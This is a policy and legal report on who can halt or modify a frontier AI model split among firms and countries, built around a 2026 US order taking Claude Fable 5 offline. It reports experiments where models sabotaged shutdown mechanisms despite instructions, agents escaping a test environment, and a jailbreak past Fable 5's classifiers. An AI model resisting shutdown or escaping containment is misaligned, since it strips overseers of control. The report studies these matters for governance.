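# Who can legally halt or modify a frontier AI model divided among firms and countries

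## What an order to stop a model needs in order to work

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, usually a large language model that writes text and computer code and, increasingly, operates other software. It is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A firm, the developer, adjusts these weights in a long computation called training until the model performs well. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable processors. Compute means these processors and the data centres that house them. Deployment means making the running model available to users through an app, a cloud service or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on someone else's machines.

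One firm can develop, host and deploy a model in one country, but several firms often share the work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern models once they are running, distinguishes the developer from the deployer, who offers the model to users or builds it into a product. It also distinguishes both from end users and from anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new material) or builds software around it. The host, which owns the servers, is often another firm.

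Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks an AI assistant to move an appointment and tell the client. The app belongs to the deployer. Its program adds standing instructions to her request, may filter it, and decides whether she has an account. The program then calls the model over the API. If the developer runs the API itself, it can refuse the call or cut the deployer off. The call goes to servers in a data centre. The host owns the servers and controls the network connection and electricity contract, while the developer usually controls the software on the servers. The model's reply goes back to the deployer's program. If the reply is an instruction to send an email, the program still has to carry it out, using a mail account to which the deployer gave it access. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, emphasizes this last step because the program is ordinary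 software. Revoking its password or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever the model has produced.

### Where someone can halt a running system

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and uses tools to carry out the steps with little supervision. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent while it runs.

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves running or undone | Who usually controls it |
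|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Developer |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the program's access to a tool, such as a mail account | The program may retry, or find another tool or route | Deployer |
| The program's server | Shuts the program down | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or its cloud host |
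| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Developer |
| The processors | Withholds the chips | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they operate afterwards | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts the electricity | Logs may be lost; effects elsewhere stay as they are | Utility or data centre |

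Perez himself says the list is not exhaustive. For example, when agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the channel they used to message one another turned out to be another place to intervene.

Closing a tool interface, or the server on which the program runs, stops one agent but leaves the model available to every other customer. To stop the model itself, someone has to act on the model, its servers, the processors or the power, and even then only the copies on those machines stop. No halt at any of these sites recalls an email already sent or reverses a payment already made. The table also lists the developer as controlling the model's servers, which fits a firm with its own data centres. If the developer rents its machines, their owner can switch them off too, and this case matters more here because the owner may be in another country.

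### Halting and modifying

Halting a model means stopping it from running or making it unavailable, everywhere or in one territory, while modifying it means changing how it behaves. A host can halt a model without understanding it, by cutting the power or closing the customer's account, but usually cannot modify it. Retraining requires the full weights, a great deal of compute, suitable data and people who know how the model was built. A firm that rents out servers ordinarily lacks that knowledge and has no right to access or change its customer's files.

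An easier kind of modification leaves the weights alone and changes the filters and standing instructions around them. Developers and deployers can each do this for the layer they control. For example, an insurance company could, within hours, make its own assistant refuse medical questions without changing anything for the model's other customers.

Instructing a model to stop is not a dependable way of halting it. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above anything the user types. These experiments used engineered dilemmas, but Perez also cites a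 benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%. Both rates are high enough that it makes sense for an order to target the controls outside the model.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy and enough hardware can fine-tune it. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls the developer built into the model, while controls on an outside platform can survive. Those outside controls do not constrain someone who runs the model on their own machine.

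Fewer parties can carry out an order to modify a closed model than an order to halt it. A state that can reach only the host can have the model switched off on those servers, but its only way to get the weights changed is to threaten that shutdown and wait for the developer to respond.

### Making rules, trying cases, enforcing

Whether someone who is able to stop a model can be made to do so depends on jurisdiction. For example, a developer in country A might own a model that runs on servers in country B, while a local firm in country C offers it to users there through an app. Which of the three countries may regulate the model?

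American lawyers often start from the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute. The fourth Restatement of US foreign relations law divides a state's jurisdiction into three kinds, and Ryngaert (2021) adopts this division in a commentary, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power to compel compliance. Different rules govern each kind, and a state can have jurisdiction to prescribe and adjudicate without jurisdiction to enforce.

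Of a state's legal powers, rule-making reaches furthest. Under the 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may make law for conduct and things within its territory, for its own nationals wherever they are, and for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces wording from the fourth edition that keeps both territory and substantial effects as grounds. On these grounds, A, B and C all appear to have sound claims to regulate the model, A because the developer is its national, B because the servers are in its territory, and C because the app operates and has effects there.

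The fourth Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates, and some links are too weak to qualify. Ryngaert doubts whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank gives the United States such a connection. By the same reasoning, a country whose cables merely carry the insurance employee's request would have a weak claim to regulate the model.

But none of this settles which of A, B and C should give way if they disagree. The 1987 Restatement included a rule of this kind, a duty under international law to refrain from unreasonable claims over matters connected with other states. The Fourth Restatement treats it only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to make reasonableness a rule of customary law, but he thinks it can still be drawn from broader principles such as non-intervention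 and the ban on abusing a right. In one of his examples, from 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers already covered by British competition law, and saw no conflict between the two.

A court in C may be entitled to hear a claim against the developer in A, and may rule against the developer in its absence. But someone must then enforce the judgment where the server or its owner is, and one state may not exercise its authority inside another without that state's consent.

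A's courts will usually refuse to enforce a penalty imposed by C's regulator. In the UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023), a dispute over Danish tax refunds, Lord Lloyd-Jones restated the rule that English courts will not hear an action to enforce, directly or indirectly, a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign state. He cited the leading English textbook, which calls the bar on enforcing foreign penal and tax laws almost universal. He preferred the reason given in a 1955 case in which India tried to collect a tax debt in England, that a demand for tax extends the sovereign power that imposed the tax, and a state that asserts such power inside another offends against the other's independence. American judges have relied more on the risk that judging a foreign state's public laws would embarrass the two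 governments. Lord Lloyd-Jones found this unconvincing because English courts already often criticise foreign states in asylum and extradition cases.

The bar on indirect enforcement stops a state from having someone else bring its claim in a foreign court. In an Irish case of 1950, the British tax authority was the sole creditor of a Scottish company whose director had emptied it of assets. The authority had a liquidator appointed, who sued the director in Ireland in the company's name. The Irish judge dismissed the case because it was in substance a tax claim.

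The authorities in *Solo Capital* mostly concern tax, so applying them to AI requires a small inference, but a fine for defying an AI regulator looks like a fairly plain case of public law. A court may still recognise a foreign public law as a relevant fact where nobody is asking to enforce it, and states can lift the bar on enforcement by treaty, as many have for tax debts. Private claims are also easier to enforce abroad. *International Comity in American Law* traces the enforcement of foreign judgments in the United States to comity, the respect that one legal system extends to another, so a company that wins damages in C may be able to collect in A where C's regulator could not.

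A dispute about websites illustrates this. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to many American services with no physical presence in Britain. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) recounts that two American forums sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025, claiming that its demands violated their constitutional rights and that it had not served some documents properly under the treaty between the two countries. The argument was about what force the British rule had in America. Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* notes that if 4chan successfully resisted a fine, Ofcom could seek court orders for British internet providers to block the site, have it removed from search results, and restrict its payment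 processing. These measures all rely on third parties, and none would stop Americans from reaching the site. C could treat the model in much the same way.

### Three conditions for an effective order

An order to halt or modify a model works, then, if three things hold at once:

1. The body that issues it has legal authority over this model and this kind of measure.
2. The recipient is within reach, through its people, offices, servers, money or other property.
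3. The recipient is technically able to do what the order demands.

The first condition requires more than jurisdiction to prescribe. C may have the right to pass a law about the model but not have done so, or its law may let a regulator impose fines but not suspend a service. Such gaps appear to be common, since only seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey contain binding requirements about stopping.

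Reach is partly a matter of degree. A developer with no office in country C may still have money in a bank there, or revenue it does not want to lose. The threat of losing revenue is commercial leverage rather than enforcement, and it works only while the developer values the market more than it dislikes the order.

The third condition, that the recipient is able to carry out the order, can fail even when a powerful state gives a clear order to an obedient firm. The deployer in C, for example, can take down its app but cannot retrain the model. A recipient may also be able to halt everything but not just the part that the order names. In June 2026, the US government told the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

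When a model is divided among firms and countries, the three conditions tend to be met in different places. The victims are in C, which may also have the statute, while the machines are in B and the only firm that can change the weights is in A. Perez describes the same mismatch between actors, saying that whoever has authority to halt a system may lack the capacity, and whoever first sees the danger may have neither. He also describes a case in which a lasting halt requires permissions held by several parties, so the capacity to stop exists but no one party can use it alone.

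### Needed parts and independent copies

How the division affects the answer depends mostly on what the firms have divided. Two versions of the invented model give opposite results.

In the first case, each country holds a part the model cannot run without. The developer in A keeps a digital key that the servers must fetch every morning before they will load the weights. The host in B owns the only servers set up to run them. The firm in C runs the only gateway through which requests can reach those servers. Any one of the three governments can halt the model without help from a foreign court, by ordering the firm on its own soil to withhold its part.

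In the second version, each country holds a full copy of the weights on its own machines and can run it without the others. If A orders its firm to stop, the copies in B and C keep running. A complete halt requires action against all three holders, so it fails if even one government declines or neglects to act.

Suppose a model has *n* holders in *n* different countries, and each government independently orders a halt with probability *p*. If each holder has a part the model needs to run, the model stops with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each holder has an independent copy, all the copies stop with probability *p*ⁿ. For three countries and *p* = 50%, these probabilities are 87.5% and 12.5%. For ten countries and *p* = 90%, a model split into needed parts is practically certain to stop, but all ten copies stop only about 35% of the time. Real governments don't decide independently. Allies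 tend to act together, and a rival may keep its copy running precisely because the other side wants it off. Still, whatever the exact numbers, more holders make a complete halt easier when the model is split into needed parts and harder when each holder has a copy.

When a model needs all of its parts to run, stopping it is easier but not necessarily better, because the most nervous or most hostile of the three governments can shut it down for everyone, including hospitals and banks in the other two countries that rely on it.

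Modifying the model works differently from halting it. In the first version, only someone with access to the weights and the means to retrain them can change what the model has learned, so B and C can prevent it from running but can't directly modify it. In the second version, each holder can alter its own copy, but this doesn't change the other copies.

The Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008, is an earlier example of the copies problem. Containing it took antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers, brought together by the body that coordinates internet addresses. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

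Whether a part is needed can also change over time. C's gateway is needed only until somebody in another country builds a second one, which might take an afternoon. B's servers are harder to replace, though a developer with a copy of the weights can rent others. Some researchers propose deliberately creating a needed part, in the form of processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a licence. This would give the chip maker's country lasting control over machines that use those processors anywhere. A part can stop being needed more quickly, and that change is much harder to undo. Once somebody publishes or steals the full weights, each download is an independent copy, and an order to the developer in A cannot recall it.

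## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide

Anthropic, an American developer, keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself. So in June 2026, an order to that one company was enough to cut off every customer in the world from two of the models, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack.

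At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, with no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

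Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted organisations listed in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it did not apply to Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own apps and API, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could.

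### A ban or a licence requirement

People described the first letter differently, partly because few of them had seen it. On the night it arrived, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, but the government said little else. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) had to infer the legal basis from press reports. In October, Perez still treated the directive as unpublished.

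The department did not release the letter, but according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. He explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction.

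In law, the letter imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic still described its effect fairly, since the company had no licence that evening and could hardly get one in 90 minutes. The distinction matters because export law lets Commerce require licences for exports but doesn't obviously let it recall a product from Americans in the US, and Commerce never claimed that it did. Those users lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from the others.

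The licence requirement also implied that the models could be restored by application, but Lutnick's later letters instead removed the requirement, first for a list of organisations and then altogether. As a result, nobody outside learned what standard an application would have had to meet. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives had asked him what criteria he would use to lift the restriction, who would decide, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether other developers had received similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

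### The route through export law

The Export Administration Regulations govern American goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most controls apply to a list of items that need a licence for some or all destinations. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts more than 3,000 entries on the list, each describing a kind of item. Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what, and these can apply to unlisted items.

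Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. A section of the 2018 Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

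BIS gives such notice in an "is informed" letter, a confidential message to one company that takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. These letters are routine, and HSF Kramer mentions one sent to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. Just Security adds that they usually concern particular foreign buyers, whereas this one concerned every foreign national. That scope is hard to reconcile with the regulation behind the letter. A risk that Chinese or Russian intelligence might obtain the model is a reason to keep it from people connected with those services, and perhaps from people in those countries, but much less clearly a reason to keep it from a hospital in Denmark.

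The House members also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that, on their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing a controlled chip design to an engineer from India in Texas legally counts as an export to India. The rule does not treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons.

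### Whether using a model over an API is an export

Whether a foreign person has received an export depends on what reaches them, and none of this shows that typing a question into Fable 5 is enough.

| What the foreign person gets | Is it an export under existing rules? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights on a server abroad | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item | The technology itself leaves the country |
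| Access to the weights as an Anthropic employee in the US | Probably, as a deemed export | The employee handles the technology |
| An ordinary answer over the API | Doubtful | The weights and code stay on the server |
| An answer containing working attack code | Arguable | The answer may itself be controlled information |

BIS's past guidance weighs against treating an ordinary answer from the model, by far the most common case, as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The whole cloud industry has relied on these opinions. The Harvard essay also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as a release of it. Fable 5's customers never see its weights, architecture or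 source code.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat a release. The comparison is sound, but it covers only foreigners inside the United States. For customers abroad, the letter relied on the simpler idea of sending the model out of the country, and the model doesn't go anywhere when somebody queries it.

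Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. So if a model tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the reply itself might be an export. This would justify stopping those particular replies, but to stop all replies, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous ones. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. It named the two models as the controlled items and, as both Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay point out, identified nothing that their answers would help anyone to develop.

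Anthropic might also have claimed the exemption for published software, an argument the Harvard essay considers plausible. It seems weak, because LawAI says the software must be available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and Anthropic let people use Fable 5 but not copy it.

Under the existing rules, Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use of the model. Rozenshtein notes that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so the part of the order with the strongest legal basis would mainly affect the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

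Anthropic obeyed the whole letter anyway and chose to negotiate rather than sue. Of the three conditions for an effective order, legal authority was shaky, but reach and technical ability were beyond doubt, at least for a complete halt. The weak legal authority made no difference to the outcome, because a doubtful order halts a model as fast as a sound one when the company is in the government's own country, faces criminal penalties and has an hour and a half to decide.

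### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress has been considering a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), that would amend the 2018 Act to let Commerce control remote access to items as well as their shipment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, presents the bill in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* chiefly as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other people's data centres, but says it could also affect how BIS reads its powers over remote access to AI models. Critics of the June letter argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if Commerce already had it.

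The bill concerns remote access to items already subject to the regulations. If it passed, Commerce would still have to impose controls on a model like Fable 5 itself, through a listing or another letter.

The House passed the bill in January 2026. Four senators had introduced a companion bill, U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the month before, and it went to the Banking Committee. In June, a coalition letter publicised by FDD Action (2026) urged Congress to add the bill to the annual defence bill. In July, a press report reproduced by the Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named three other chip bills as likely additions to the Senate version, but not this one. In mid-November, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed. If it does not become law before the current Congress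 ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which WilmerHale reads as an expansion of the bureau's claimed authority over computing services. The rule covers chips in data centres rather than conversations with models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule, effective 19 November, also formally removed the weights of the most advanced models from the control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce that rule since May 2025. Unless Commerce writes a new rule, a future order against a particular model would therefore probably have to be another company-specific letter.

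### How serious the bypass was

Commerce gave no public reason for the June letter at the time. The fullest statement of the government's case that Rozenshtein reports comes from David Sacks, the former lead White House official on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

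Anthropic replied on 12 June that the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. Outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

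By 30 June, after two weeks studying the evidence, Anthropic had confirmed that researchers at Amazon discovered the bypass. Its first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company now disclosed. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

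If those results are right, the halt took very little away from attackers, who could turn to any of the eight. This is the best evidence on the public record and it favours Anthropic, but it also comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also cover only what this bypass produced, and officials may have worried about what a better one could do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using the full abilities of a system that Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

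Anthropic addresses that worry with what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets past them usually gets an answer to one of those requests and gains nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was such a case. Whether a more skilled attacker could get further would have to be tested, and the company concedes that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

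The government's motive is also unclear. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times report, noted that the administration had had access to Mythos for several weeks and had let the release go ahead. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over the military use of its models, which the company was fighting in court. The Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June letter, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other firms. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but outsiders cannot rule that out because the letter was confidential and gave no reasons.

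### A modification obtained through a halt

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

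This changed the filters around Fable 5; Anthropic reports no retraining of the model itself. The quoted passages of Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to build a classifier, and export law would be an odd basis for telling it to. The government could keep the model offline and Anthropic could change it, so the change came out of bargaining between them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. If they also thought this of the old safeguards, their view is hard to reconcile with the decision to shut the model down.

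Besides the classifier, Anthropic committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, according to the letter of 26 June. The company's own list of commitments includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic presents these as extensions of work already under way, and some of them were. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the settlement's terms deserve as much scrutiny as the order.

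HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. This change may matter more next time, because a developer that can sort its users by nationality can obey an order like this one without cutting off Americans. Such an order would be less drastic, and the government would face less domestic opposition to issuing it.

### Amazon and the other cloud hosts

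Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies some of its compute, and sells access to Claude models through AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It is also a partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers found the bypass, and the company then helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. Since the settlement, Amazon has been working with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

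Mayer Brown, citing press reports, says that a US company took the concern to senior officials, and Rozenshtein says the company was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic confirms only that the government became aware of the Amazon report. If Amazon did raise the concern, a company hosting the model prompted the halt without using its control of the servers. Amazon's many skilled technical staff, close contact with the model and access to government may matter more than its control of the hardware. Its investment in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to keep quiet, which may have made officials take the warning more seriously.

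Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service had been offering Fable 5 to their own customers. Anthropic's withdrawal covered them too, so nobody had to decide whether any of them would have broken the law by continuing to serve it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that could call either model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version, and to ask whether any supplier was still passing requests through. The worry was that the deemed-export rule might also apply to companies that deployed the models. For example, an American bank whose internal assistant ran on Fable 5 would be giving access to any foreign contractor who used the assistant, perhaps without knowing which model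 was behind it.

### What customers could do about it

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that firms and public bodies in allied countries got no notice of the shutdown and had no redress under their contracts. Anthropic would have answered any claim by saying that it was obeying the law, which left the US government as the target.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with some developers working in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and called the harm to its business "existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the government had exceeded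 its powers under the export statute. Legion did not blame Anthropic. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint as saying that the company acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has shielded from presidential sanctions under a different law.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed. American courts generally won't decide a dispute about an order that is no longer in force, unless the order is likely to return, so the withdrawal may well have removed the best chance of a ruling. No court appears to have decided whether access to a model is an export. That uncertainty favours Commerce, which can send the same letter again and withdraw it before a judge rules on the merits.

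Legion could at least sue in its own country. A Berlin firm with the same loss would have to hire American lawyers and sue in Washington, because a German judge cannot make the Commerce Department lift an order.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government got OpenAI to limit the release of another model, GPT-5.6, without issuing an order. HSF Kramer reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. OpenAI announced on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, that it would do so. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it had told the government which partners were taking part. It had released the model more widely by 9 July.

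Perez says that OpenAI complied under protest and that the government's leverage depended on voluntary agreements. In the first, from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, but expressly created no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. On 12 June, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two new models under another law.

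OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but by 26 June it had seen Anthropic go two weeks without its best product. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the review can be under the threat of sudden export controls. The delay was gentler than the Anthropic shutdown because it didn't take away a model people already relied on, and it affected Americans and foreigners alike. It was also harder to contest, because customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no government order to challenge in court, as Legion did, only a company's decision about its own launch date.

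### Dependence on decisions made in Washington

Foreign governments could not overrule either decision, and Commerce did not need consent from anyone abroad. Its instruction to an American company in the United States affected every country where people used the model. Ofcom, the British regulator, was in the opposite position with 4chan because it had a rule but no company in Britain to enforce it against.

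Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, treat the order as a security problem for every state without a frontier developer. Governments increasingly want these models to defend their networks, but the producing state can withdraw them within days, even from allies. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic servers, keeping open-weight models in reserve, and pooling resources with neighbours. They think only a handful of countries could train a rival to the leading models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power.

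These responses give different amounts of protection. A government that guarantees access can break its promise in the emergency the guarantee was meant for. Domestic servers help only if they hold the weights and the developer cannot switch them off remotely. Anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model has an independent copy that a letter from Lutnick cannot take offline.

That safety comes with a loss of capability. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which planned to publish its weights that month. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American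 models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the full benefit of that lead. Woodward and Rogoyski also think relying on open weights is more politically exposed than people assume. A European ministry that moved to Kimi K3 would be out of reach of a Commerce Department letter, but it would depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

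## The European Commission's power to withdraw a model made abroad

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline because Anthropic was under its jurisdiction. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, is in a weaker position because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Unlike Commerce, however, it has a statute that plainly covers the measure. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lets the Commission tell a developer anywhere in the world to withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By early December it had sent out many questions but had not withdrawn any models.

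### Who counts as the provider

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks, from an AI system, which is a finished product that contains a model, such as a chatbot. Orders about the model go to its provider. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission describes the provider as whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, for payment or free. Where the provider is based makes no difference.

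The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test for a general-purpose model. The model must be able to generate language, and its training must have used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could do serious harm across the EU. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce such risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

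A developer usually remains the provider when other companies distribute its model. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer uploads a model to another firm's repository and is still the provider. The developer is also the provider if the model reaches Europe only inside another company's product, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. In that case, the company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company may have only API access, and would then have to give the AI Office documents about a training run it never saw.

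### When altering a model makes a firm its provider

Many companies fine-tune a model before they use it. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

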